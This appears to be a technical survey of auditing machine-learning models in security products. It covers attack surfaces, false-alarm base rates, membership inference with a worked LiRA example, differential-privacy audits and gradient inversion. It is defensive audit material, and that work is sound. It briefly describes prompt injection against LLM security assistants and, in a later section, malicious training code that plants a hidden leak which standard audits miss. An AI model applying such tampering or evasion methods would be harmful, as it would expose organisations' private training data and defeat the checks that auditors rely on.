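# Auditing machine-learning models in security products: data leakage, opacity and the model as a point of attack

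## How machine learning is used in security products

Security products are software and services that organisations buy or run to detect, block and investigate attacks on their computers. They include antivirus programs, email filters, network intrusion detectors, vulnerability scanners and tools that sort alerts for analysts. For a long time most of them relied on signatures. An analyst took apart a known piece of malware and wrote a pattern that identified it, which the vendor sent to every customer. Signatures raise few false alarms, but a malware author can often evade one by changing the program's form without changing its function. There is also too much new malware for analysts to examine by hand. Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues (2026), in *FDM*, cite a count by the AV-TEST Institute, a testing laboratory, of more than 30 million new strains of malware and potentially unwanted programs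 in the first half of 2026.

Security vendors use machine learning to derive detection rules from examples instead of writing the rules themselves. They collect files labelled malicious or benign, and a training algorithm finds a rule that separates the two. The resulting model can flag a file that no analyst has seen. The product's ML component consists of the model and the code, data and settings that feed it and act on its output.

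Unlike most trained models, a malware detector works on input from people who want it to give a wrong answer. Customers trust its judgment of that input, so the detector may be the weak point. An attacker might get a malicious file past it, make it block something harmless, or learn from its answers which files the vendor trained it on. How likely each of these is depends on the attack surface, which is every point where an attacker can supply input to the system, read from it or change it.

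### One file's path through an endpoint product

An endpoint product protects single machines such as laptops and servers. On 24 October 2017 a Windows Defender user in St Petersburg downloaded FlashUtil.exe from a malicious website. The file was newly released ransomware posing as a Flash update. Over the next few seconds, according to Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017), the antivirus scanned the file, found it suspicious and queried Microsoft's cloud service. Several models there, working only from metadata (facts about the file, without the file itself), also rated it suspicious, but the probability was too low to block it. The service had the machine lock the file, upload it and wait while other models analysed it.

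The chain begins when the product's agent on the machine records telemetry, data on files, processes, traffic and users. Microsoft's documentation gives examples of the metadata that Defender sends to the cloud, such as file hashes, signer information, the parent process, the address the file came from, connection IPs and the machine's geographical location. According to the same documentation, the metadata contains no personal data, and Defender hashes information such as file names. But the table of examples has entries for the file name and the real path, so an auditor would want to look at the traffic itself.

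Feature extraction then turns the file into the numbers that the model takes as input. CrowdStrike (2022), which sells an endpoint product called Falcon, describes a list of thousands of decimal numbers per file. Software on the customer's machine, which CrowdStrike calls the sensor, uploads this list. Some customers keep their files in-house, but the vendor still receives the numbers and can run a new model on them to see how it would have classified the files.

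The model returns a score, which the product compares with a threshold to reach a verdict of malicious or benign. The threshold is a policy choice, because a lower one catches more malware but also blocks more harmless software. Models on the user's machine have to be small and fast, so larger ones in the cloud handle the doubtful cases. Products also combine ML models with other detection methods, and Microsoft's list of Defender's engines includes expert-written rules, heuristics, memory scanning and an emulator.

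If the metadata is inconclusive, the product may request the file itself. By default, Defender automatically uploads file types that rarely contain personal data, such as .exe and .dll, and asks the user before uploading files that are likely to contain it. An administrator can turn off sample uploads, but Defender still sends metadata about detections.

Malware detectors become less accurate over time because attackers change their programs until the malware in circulation no longer resembles the malware in the training set, a problem researchers call concept drift. According to *Trident* (2026), the usual remedy is for experts to periodically label some new samples and retrain the model with them added to the training set, which works but is slow and expensive. CrowdStrike reported taking in about 86 million new file hashes a day and adding the files behind wrong detections to the next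 round of training. CrowdStrike's *From Data to Deployment* says that training takes one day and the manual part of evaluation takes one hour. Anyone who can get files into such a collection has some influence on the next model. In 2015, according to the textbook chapter *Security and Privacy*, an antivirus company alleged that a competitor had uploaded benign files to its web portal as viruses so that its product would raise false alarms.

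In the last stage of the six-stage cycle that Vhito and colleagues describe, the vendor pushes the new model and signatures to all endpoints. A product that a laboratory tested in March may therefore contain a different model in April.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, proposed mapping the attack surface in this way, along the path of the data. They also separated the surface from the strength of the attacker. An insider who holds a network detector's model and an eavesdropper who sees only the traffic face the same surface, but the insider knows far more. For an endpoint product the map looks roughly like this:

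| Step | Who can read | Who can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Local administrators; the vendor, for whatever the product sends | The file's author, who chooses every byte; malware already on the machine |
| Feature extraction | The vendor; anyone who takes apart the code on the endpoint | The vendor; the file's author, through the properties that the extractor measures |
| Model and score | The vendor; for a model stored on the endpoint, a skilled customer | The vendor; suppliers of pre-trained models or code libraries |
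| Threshold and verdict | Anyone who can submit a file and see whether the product blocks it | The vendor; the customer's administrator, through settings and exceptions |
| Upload | The vendor's analysts and cloud staff | The customer's administrator, who decides what may leave |
| Retraining | The vendor's data scientists and labellers | Anyone whose files or reports enter the collection |
| Update | Every customer, including an attacker who buys the product | The vendor; an intruder in the vendor's release system |

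### How other products differ

An email filter usually runs on a server, where the sender cannot inspect it. The sender does control the input, and if the filter learns from users' spam reports, outsiders can also supply some of its training labels. Since the early filters, spammers have misspelled suspicious words and added harmless ones to try to evade detection.

Network intrusion detectors read passing packets or summaries of connections, rather than files they could lock and upload. They often learn what normal activity looks like from unlabelled traffic, and may respond by filtering all other traffic from an address. An attacker's traffic still has to function on the network. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reports that manipulation methods developed for images therefore cannot be applied directly to network data, because they produce traffic that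 could not exist.

Vulnerability predictors differ from the other products in assessing weaknesses rather than attacks. Some estimate from source code whether a function is faulty, and others, such as CrowdStrike's ExPRT.AI, rank known flaws by urgency. When a predictor misses or underrates a dangerous flaw, no alarm goes off and the patch comes later.

Assistants built on language models are used after other tools have raised alerts. CrowdStrike advertises one, Charlotte AI, that sends several software agents to investigate an attack in parallel and returns a single verdict with response actions ready to run. Because such an assistant reads text that attackers may have written, it is exposed to prompt injection, in which the model follows text in its data as an instruction.

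### Levels of access and types of attack

What an attacker or auditor can do with a model depends on how much of it they can see. With black-box access, they can submit inputs and see outputs but know almost nothing else. White-box access means full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. Grey-box access covers everything in between. NIST points out that in cybersecurity, knowing which features the product extracts is very useful, even without full access. Someone who knows what the extractor measures can tell which changes to a file will affect the model's input.

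Four attacks recur in the literature. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. Model extraction means querying a model and training a copy, called a surrogate model, on its answers. Evasion means changing a malicious input so that the detector fails to flag it. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (CERT Coordination Center, 2019) records this weakness in one commercial antivirus. Poisoning means corrupting a model by tampering with its training data or labels.

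Auditors generally ask for more access and vendors resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. How much access an auditor needs seems to depend on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to the model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their size. Queries and size mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Access was decisive for catching a developer who had reported the model's response to a different input. The classifiers were small and unrelated to malware, but an auditor who relies on outputs supplied by a security vendor runs the same risk of substitution.

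### Why half the alarms can be wrong

Suppose a product examines 1,000,000 files a day, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. It flags 99% of the malicious files (its true-positive rate) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones (its false-positive rate). Each day it raises 990 true alarms, misses 10 malicious files, and raises 999 false alarms on the 999,000 benign files. Just under half of its 1,989 alarms are correct.

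In general, with base rate *b* (how common malicious files are among everything examined), true-positive rate *TPR* and false-positive rate *FPR*:

share of alarms that are right = (*b* × *TPR*) / (*b* × *TPR* + (1 − *b*) × *FPR*)

A perfect true-positive rate would raise the share of correct alarms only from 49.8% to 50.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 91%. If malicious files are ten times rarer than assumed, the unchanged detector's share falls to 9%. On a test set that is half malware, the same detector would be right in 99.9% of its alarms, so a buyer can learn little about daily use from a result on a balanced test set.

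*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about intrusion detectors. Its example is a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were guesses, and the accuracy of any such calculation depends on its base rate. Axelsson also expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to learn to ignore all alarms. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) raises the same concern about users of antivirus software.

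False alarms are not independent, because wrongly flagging one popular program can set off alarms on thousands of machines at once. CrowdStrike warns that a single wrong verdict can trigger automatic clean-up that takes down services. It therefore runs each new model over widespread files before release, and an auditor can ask for the results.

### Does the model need an audit of its own?

Opinion is divided on how a model's security relates to that of the system that hosts it. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) contains early forms of both positions: that a model can only be as secure as its host system, and that the system's security can depend on the model.

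The case for a separate audit starts from that dependence. A model has faults that ordinary software lacks, and its makers cannot always explain them. CrowdStrike concedes that the reasons for a wrong detection can be hard to understand, and writes elsewhere that AI has "its own distinct attack surface". A model also changes each time it is retrained, so *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) calls for security tools that log who changed the model, how far it has drifted and how its error rates move. The most direct evidence comes from *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), by Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, who had full access to deployed ML systems with millions of users. They often traced vulnerabilities to the program logic that combined several models' outputs. Testing each model alone, or treating the models as a black box, would have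 missed those vulnerabilities.

The other camp regards the model as one layer among many and thinks ordinary product testing covers it. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence, in which an attacker has to get past several layers that each mix ML with other techniques. The early layers stop bulk attacks, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. The group also searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool a model. For network detectors, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier studies neglected how modern models change over time. Retraining is a concern for auditors, but it also makes attacks harder.

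Layered defenses help most against laboratory-style evasion, but even there they have a weakness. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a commercial phishing detector and found web pages that had troubled it with tricks known for decades. According to NIST's account, 100 of the 4,600 pages that the image classifier had marked uncertain were adversarial, so attackers may not need sophisticated methods. Layers do little against the other risks. A signature engine beside the model does not stop training data from leaking through the model, and where any one engine can block a file, adding engines leads to more wrong blocks. After the Cylance case, the CERT Coordination Center advised developers to test the ML tool with known attack toolkits and to keep signatures and rules running beside it.

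Product tests are useful, but they are not audits. A detection benchmark scores a product or model on a fixed set of samples. It does not specify what score would be good enough, and it assumes an attacker who never adapts, which Evtimov and colleagues call a static threat model. A compliance checklist does set requirements, but a vendor can tick "monitors for drift" without anyone examining the drift.

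An audit needs a baseline fixed in advance, which *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) divides into technical specifications, legal requirements and voluntary ethical principles. It also needs evidence, and Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take their conditions for it from aerospace: independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the level where the fault would occur, so that a claim about the whole system is backed by a test of the whole system. Few AI audits meet these conditions. Of the 58 documents on system-level audits in their review, nearly two thirds proposed an approach without applying an existing one.

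*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes two senses of "AI audit". In the narrow sense, outsiders study a system's behaviour without the provider's approval, while the broad sense requires the provider's cooperation. A narrow audit of a security product can test its verdicts and check for some data leakage, but it cannot examine the vendor's training data, labels or release process. Examining these requires documents, interviews and a written agreement on access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which deals with the leading AI companies, proposes that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as auditors already do in other fields.

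## What a security model can reveal about its training data

Security vendors train models on material that its owners would not publish. Endpoint products learn from files collected from customers' machines, including companies' in-house programs. Email filters learn from messages and users' reports about them. A vulnerability predictor may learn from private source code, including its unfixed flaws. Network records can show how an organisation's network is laid out and when its staff are at work. *FedDef* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists the typical inputs to an intrusion detector: source and destination addresses and ports, protocols, arrival times, packet sizes and flow rates.

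A model can compromise the privacy of its training data even though it contains only numbers adjusted during training, not the records as such. Many products also reduce a file to a list of features before the model processes it, but *Don't Trust Us* (2026), which proposes a more private way of detecting Android malware, points out that extracted features may still encode sensitive data, such as bytes from network packets. A model can also store more about individual records than its task requires, which researchers call memorisation.

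The kind of leak determines what an outsider learns. Membership inference reveals only whether a record the outsider already holds was in the training data. That may be enough for a malware author who wants to know whether a vendor has a copy of a new tool, or for someone checking whether a rival's source code went into a vulnerability predictor. Property inference reveals a general fact about the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) cites a classifier trained on Bitcoin logs that revealed whether the machines behind the logs were patched against the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws. Reconstruction recovers the training records themselves.

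Auditors mostly test for membership inference because it is the easiest of these attacks, although it reveals the least. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) reason in *Debugging Differential Privacy* that if nobody can tell whether a record was in the training set, nobody can extract the record either. A model that withstands a strong membership test is therefore probably safe from reconstruction, but one that fails may or may not leak whole records.

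### Membership inference step by step

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They tested it on classifiers built with commercial training services from Google, Amazon and others, using data that included hospital discharge records, and found that it could work with only black-box access to the model.

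Training lowers a model's loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. The loss therefore tends to be lower on training records than on comparable new ones, and membership inference attacks exploit this difference. In the simplest attack, the attacker picks a cut-off and classifies every record with a loss below it as part of the training set.

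An attack that relies only on a model's confidence confuses members, the records the model was trained on, with records that are easy to classify. Almost any malware detector will confidently rate a popular web browser benign, whether or not the browser was in its training set. A payroll program that one company wrote for itself is harder to classify, so a detector may be confident about it only because it was in the training set. The attacker therefore needs to know how the model would treat the same file without having trained on it. Shokri and colleagues estimated how models treat members and non-members differently by using shadow models, which the attacker trains on similar data to imitate the target. Because the attacker knows what went into each shadow model, they can compare its answers on members and non-members.

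Carlini and colleagues developed the comparison into a statistical test for each record, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which later studies treat as the benchmark. It works like this:

1. The attacker gathers data resembling the target's training set and trains many shadow models, half of them on samples that include the record and half on samples without it.
2. Each shadow model gives a probability *p* for the record's correct label. The attacker converts it to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because on this scale the results for one record form roughly a bell curve.
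3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to the models that did not.
4. The attacker queries the target model, converts its answer in the same way, and divides the height of the "trained on it" curve at that point by the height of the "did not" curve.
5. If the ratio is above a cut-off, the attacker concludes that the record was a member. Raising the cut-off lowers the false-positive rate.

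Suppose the shadow models that trained on the payroll program average 6 on this scale (a 99.75% probability of benign), the others average 2 (88%), and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model's output converts to 5, the curve for models trained on the program is e⁴, or about 55, times as high there as the other curve, which is strong evidence that the target also trained on it. For the browser, the two curves would nearly coincide, so the ratio would be close to 1 whatever the target's output.

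The attacker needs the model's score, the correct label, similar data and a lot of computing power. Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most of their datasets. Their small image classifiers took six minutes each to train, so a full set took about 26 hours. They also tried an offline version, in which the attacker trains the shadow models in advance, all without the record being tested. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most 20% fewer members than the main attack. Bindschaedler and Shokri (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, developed a similar test at about the same time and released it in the tool Privacy Meter.

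Customers of a security product often see only the verdict. Some attacks need nothing more, but Carlini and colleagues left open whether these succeed at low false-positive rates. The vendor has the scores, the labels and the training set, so an auditor working with the vendor can run a much stronger test than an outsider.

### Why the false-positive rate has to be low

Many studies have reported an attack's accuracy on a set of records, half of which were in the training data. Carlini and colleagues objected to this measure by comparing two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone.

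In "Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles", the simple loss attack had an accuracy of 60% on an image classifier, but only 48% of the images it rated as the most likely members (the 1% with the lowest loss) were members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members. At the same rate, LiRA found 8.4% of the members for that classifier, 27.6% for a classifier with more categories, and 1.4% for a small language model. At low false-positive rates, an image model with 90% accuracy on new data was easier to attack than one with 65%, so good accuracy does not guarantee privacy.

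Suppose an auditor runs a membership-inference attack on a malware detector, using 10,000 files from its training set and 10,000 others. The attack flags 200 of the training files (2%) and 10 of the others (0.1%) as training data. Its overall accuracy is 50.95%, barely better than guessing, but 95% of the files it flags (200 of 210) are from the training set.

The 95% figure holds only if half of the candidates are members. The formula for the share of correct alarms also applies here, with the share of candidates that are members as the base rate. If one candidate in 1,000 is a member, only about 2% of flagged files are members. An outsider who searches through public files would be wrong about nearly all the files they flag. Someone with a short list of documents that a company has probably uploaded would do much better.

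Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, think that earlier studies overstated the danger of membership inference. They gave the attacker 256 shadow models but trained the target with standard techniques against overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit its training records better than new ones. They also made the attacker set the cut-off for flagging a record as a member from the shadow models alone, and assumed that at most 10% of the candidates were members. Under these conditions LiRA became much weaker, and the share of its flags that were correct often fell substantially from near 100%. Starting from a model pretrained on other data weakened the attack further and improved the target's accuracy. They tested the attack on images and shopping records.

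Their findings on repeatability matter for anyone who wants a list of exposed customers, because the set of records that LiRA flagged at very low false-positive rates changed a great deal when the models were retrained. A study they cite found that two runs of the same attack shared fewer than 40% of their flagged records. Ranking records by likelihood ratio was more stable, though the very top of the ranking still shifted.

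In *Membership Inference Attacks Fueled by Few-Shot Learning to Detect Privacy Leakage*, Jiménez-López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) criticise measuring attacks at a fixed low false-positive rate. What that rate means depends on the size of the test set, which makes results from different studies hard to compare. With 1,000 non-members, for example, 0.1% is a single record. They also argue that measuring a leak should not take more computing than training the model did. LiRA takes far more. At CrowdStrike's figure of one day per training run, its 256 shadow models would occupy the same hardware for more than eight months.

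*Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for developers to estimate a model's leakage with less computation, because they don't have to train reference models. It found that the most exposed records are those that would have had a high loss if the model had not trained on them. Training lowers the loss on these records, so the training set has fewer high-loss records than a test set, and the difference indicates how many records are exposed. Across ten image architectures and four datasets, the estimate was typically 3.6 percentage points away from LiRA's true-positive rate. That is accurate enough to identify a model that leaks a quarter of its records, but not to distinguish 2% from zero. The explanation also suggests that unusual records are the most likely to leak. In a security product, these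 may well be the in-house programs and odd network set-ups that identify a customer.

### The differential-privacy bound

A membership test shows what one attack finds. Differential privacy limits what any attack can find. A training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every two training sets that differ in one record: the probability of any outcome with one set is at most e^ε times its probability with the other, plus δ. If the outcome is "the attack declares this record a member", the definition becomes

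true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The δ is a small allowance, often 1 in 100,000. With ε and δ both at zero, no attack can do better than guessing. With ε = 1, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most about 0.27% of the members. With ε = 7, the limit at the same false-positive rate exceeds 100%, so the bound permits an attack that finds practically every member. A vendor's statement that a model is "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε. Jebreel and Sánchez consider an ε of 1 or less meaningful.

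The usual way to obtain such a guarantee is to change the training procedure. At each step, ordinary training computes how each record in a batch would change the model and applies the combined change. Private training limits the size of each record's contribution and adds random noise to the total, which hides whether any one record was included.

Auditors use the bound in reverse, to calculate the smallest ε consistent with an attack's results. In the example above, with δ near zero, any valid guarantee for that detector must have an ε of at least ln(0.02 / 0.001) = ln 20, or about 3.0.

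That calculation treats the measured rates as exact, but the false-positive rate rests on just ten files. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) gives a formula that allows for chance:

ε ≥ ln((lowest plausible true-positive rate − δ) / highest plausible false-positive rate)

The bound also has a mirror-image version based on the attack's success at recognising non-members, and the auditor takes the larger result. The plausible limits usually come from the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation for counts. With 97.5% confidence in each limit, 200 hits in 10,000 support a true-positive rate of at least about 1.7%, and 10 false alarms in 10,000 support a false-positive rate of at most about 0.18%, which lowers the bound to about 2.2. With only 1,000 files of each kind and the same observed rates (20 hits and one false alarm), the bound would be about 0.8. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private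 Machine Learning* (2023) notes that high confidence often takes thousands or millions of observations.

These limits also assume independent trials, and 20,000 answers from one model are not quite independent because they share a training run. A stricter audit involves training many models with and without one chosen record. Tramèr and colleagues did this with an open-source private training method whose developers claimed ε = 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image. Their attack correctly identified 4,922 of the models trained on the extra image and wrongly flagged 174 of the others. Even after allowing for statistical uncertainty, these results put ε above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. The cause was a coding error that made the noise too small by a factor equal to the batch size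 of 4,096. The developers accepted the finding.

Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar errors in other private training code. They estimated that training 1,000 models, which would take about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence. An auditor could look for the same kind of mistake by running the vendor's training code on a small model, since they could not retrain a production malware detector 1,000 times.

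This kind of audit can detect leakage but cannot rule it out. *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?* (2021) stresses that a low measured ε shows only that one attack failed, and a better attack might succeed. An auditor should also check what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single files and a customer has supplied thousands, the customer has far weaker protection than ε suggests.

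### Tests on security models are few

Nearly all of these measurements come from images, text and shopping records. Few published membership tests cover malware detectors, intrusion detectors or phishing filters. Researchers have attacked malware classifiers that read a file as a greyscale picture, but CrowdStrike's product, for example, uses a long list of measured features. Phishing and spam filters learn from private mail, yet they seem to be the least studied. *Don't Trust Us* lists membership inference among the risks of Android malware detection but does not address it in its own design.

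The most detailed test concerns vulnerability predictors, which label code as vulnerable or not. Liao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models*, collected 20,000 synthetic code samples from a test suite and 2,000 samples of real code from the US National Vulnerability Database. They split the samples between a target and a shadow set and trained three kinds of predictor. BiLSTM and BiGRU are recurrent networks, which read code in sequence, and CodeBERT is a larger model pretrained on source code. They then trained two kinds of attack model on the shadow models' outputs and ran them against the target models.

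The comparison covers eight combinations of outputs. Confidence is the higher of the two class probabilities, and logits are the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities. An embedding is the model's internal representation of the code, and an attacker would need grey-box access to see it. Results are given as area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

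| Outputs given to the attack | AUC across predictors and attack models |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.48–0.52 |
| Loss | 0.47–0.78 |
| Logits | 0.48–0.51 |
| Logits and confidence | 0.48–0.52 |
| Logits and loss | 0.989–0.9999 |
| Logits, confidence and loss | 0.990–0.9999 |
| Embedding and logits | 0.48–0.52 |
| Embedding, logits and loss | 0.983–0.9996 |

The attack's jump from guesswork to near-perfection when it gets both logits and loss needs explaining. A predictor does not normally return a loss, because calculating one requires the correct label. In a two-class model the loss is ln(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. An attacker who has the logits and knows the label can calculate the loss, so the threat is conceivable. But if the attack model already has the logits, it should learn only one new thing from the loss, which label is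 correct.

Liao and colleagues suggest that signals that are weak on their own become strong when they interact. That is possible, but the loss alone already gives *m*, so the extra leakage would have to come from a link between the correct label and the level of the raw scores.

Other figures in the study add to the doubt. The median losses are near 6 for BiGRU and between 6.6 and 6.7 for CodeBERT. A two-class model that gives each label a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, while a loss of 6 means that the model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.25%. Models as accurate as Liao and colleagues report could not have such a high median loss. Either the losses are on a different scale, or they were not calculated as described. If the calculation treated members and non-members differently, the attack models might have learned to spot the mismatch between loss and logits, which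 no outsider could exploit. The study also gives the split between members and non-members as equal in one place and as 7 to 3 in another. One of its F1 scores is higher than both the precision and the recall it averages, which is impossible.

Liao and colleagues expect the synthetic code's repetitive templates to increase memorisation. Dodd and colleagues' analysis suggests the opposite, because when a training set contains many near-duplicates, the model's behaviour on one of them hardly depends on whether that one was included.

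The study gives no true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate. If its test sets were half members, its precision and recall for logits, confidence and loss together roughly imply true-positive rates above 92% at false-positive rates between about 0.1% and 4%. Taken at face value, that is far worse leakage than anything Carlini and colleagues measured. Two checks would help: giving the attack the logits and the correct label but not the recorded loss, since a real leak would still show up, and repeating the test on the 2,000 real samples alone. Without these checks, the study gives good reason to test vulnerability predictors for leakage but is poor evidence of how much they leak.

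### A leak that the usual tests miss

The tests described so far look for accidental leaks. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) studies a deliberate leak. The attacker supplies training code, which a company runs on its own data in an environment the attacker cannot access. Afterwards, the attacker can only query the finished model.

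In one attack, malicious code makes the model memorise a set of artificial records as well as learn its normal task, and the model's answers on those records encode which real records it trained on. Across 5 benchmark datasets and 13 model architectures, the attacker identified on average more than 99% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, without using shadow models. Accuracy fell by less than 1% on average, so a company that checked only the model's performance would have missed the attack.

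A standard privacy audit would not have detected the tampering either. Auditors query a model with real training records, or slight variations of them, and on these the tampered models leaked about as much as normal ones. Auditors could not test the artificial records, which only the attacker knows. To find the tampering, they would have to read the training code, especially the parts that define the loss and the model's structure, where Chen and Pattabiraman made their changes.

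They had in mind users without machine-learning expertise, such as hospitals, whereas security vendors employ specialists. But vendors also use outside code libraries, and Chen and Pattabiraman cite a survey in which, on average, more than 64% of participants admitted to using external code without inspecting it.

### Shared updates in federated training

Organisations that want a shared detector but will not pool their records can use federated training. Each participant trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the model, called an update, to a central server. The server averages the updates into a new shared model and sends it back. Cooperation helps network defence. Chen and colleagues cite a system linking eleven internet exchange points, whose operators could detect and stop up to 90% more denial-of-service attacks locally.

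However, an update can reveal the records it was computed from. To reconstruct a record, the server can start with a made-up one, calculate the update it would cause, and adjust it until the calculated update matches the real one. If the update comes from a single record, the server may not need to search. In a typical first layer, the change to the weights equals the record multiplied by the change to the layer's bias term, so dividing the weight change by the bias change recovers the record exactly. With two or more records, the changes are sums, so the division no longer works.

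Chen and colleagues tested the searching attack on intrusion detectors. In an example from KDD99, an old public set of connection records, the attack recovered a connection's duration, protocol and service exactly and closely estimated the number of bytes sent. They then used recovered harmless traffic to generate similar malicious traffic, some of which evaded Kitsune, a separate intrusion detector. Adding noise to the updates disguised the records better than the other existing defences in the KDD99 example, but did not always prevent evasion.

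The proposed defence replaces each record with an artificial one that looks very different but produces nearly the same model update. Early in training its privacy score was 1.5 to 7 times that of the next best defence, none of the generated traffic evaded Kitsune, and accuracy fell by at most 3%.

The experiments gave the attacking server considerable help, including the model's design, the batch size and the range of every feature. For larger batches, Chen and colleagues reconstructed one record at a time and held the others fixed, which a real server could do only if it already had those records.

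Researchers disagree about how far the danger extends. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes attacks that have expanded from single images to large batches, text, and leakage that builds up over many rounds. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) concludes that reconstructing images by search is improbable with modern, well-optimised models, even when an update comes from one image. All three object detectors it examined resisted in normal training, and one became vulnerable only when participants trained it in a mode meant for use after training. Resistance also grew with the complexity of the model, so intrusion detectors, which can be small networks reading a short row of numbers, may be less resistant.

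Participants in collaborative learning can also encrypt part of what they share. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) found that membership inference relies mostly on a network's last layers, and reconstruction on its first. In one case, encrypting a single layer cut membership leakage by a factor of 17.8, and training ran about four times as fast as with everything encrypted. The researchers trained on small datasets to make the models vulnerable, so the gain may be smaller for a well-trained detector. An auditor would want to know which layer the vendor encrypts, because protecting the last one does little against reconstruction.

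### Output noise, private training and their costs

The easiest defence is to return less information. A product that gives only a verdict withholds the scores that LiRA needs. Explanations attached to verdicts can also leak information about the training data, so the product can withhold those too. Vendors often have good reason to show a score, though, since customers use it to decide what to look at first.

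Liao and colleagues instead alter the model's outputs, hiding the highest logit, limiting extreme losses and adding random noise to both. Their defence needs no retraining, and it leaves the verdict unchanged because the model chooses a label before the noise is added. For CodeBERT, when the attacker could see the logits, confidence and loss, the strongest setting cut the attack's AUC from about 0.99 to 0.62. MemGuard, an older defence of the same type, cut it only to between 0.78 and 0.82.

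The doubts about the attack also apply to these figures. If the attack relied on a mismatch between loss and logits, noise would destroy the mismatch, but that would not be evidence about real privacy. The defence also makes scores much less useful for ranking, which is what many customers want from a vulnerability predictor. If the noise is new for each query, an attacker can send the same code many times and average out the noise. Liao and colleagues did not test this. Carlini and colleagues warn that stronger attacks have overcome many defences that lacked a mathematical guarantee.

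Private training has the guarantee and protects against attackers who see the whole model, but it takes much more computing and reduces accuracy. In the KDD99 example, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 98.5% when participants added noise to their updates. Jebreel and Sánchez report that ordinary measures against overfitting weaken LiRA without this drop in accuracy, and they consider the drawbacks of private training a barrier to its use in real products. Overfitting is also easy to monitor. They found that the ratio of a model's loss on test records to its loss on training records closely tracked LiRA's success, so a vendor could record it at every retraining.

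Private training may harm a malware detector more than the accuracy figure suggests. If a product examines a million files a day and nearly all of them are harmless, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would increase false alarms from about 1,000 a day to about 2,000.

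## Laboratory studies of faults hidden inside models

A model can do well in tests by relying on an unnoticed shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the attack itself. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, trained an Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google's official store and malicious apps from Chinese app markets. It classified 99.4% of the test apps correctly. The five features that counted most towards a benign verdict included the web address play.google.com, so the detector had partly learned where an app came from.

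### Why a model can be opaque

Some models are too complex to understand by reading their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code, has about 1.2 million parameters. Even with full access to the model, its developers cannot read them and learn why it flagged a function. A simpler model might solve this problem, as might an explanation method, which estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to the score.

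Other models are opaque because the vendor keeps them secret. The vendor's staff can inspect these models, but customers and outside auditors cannot unless a contract gives them access.

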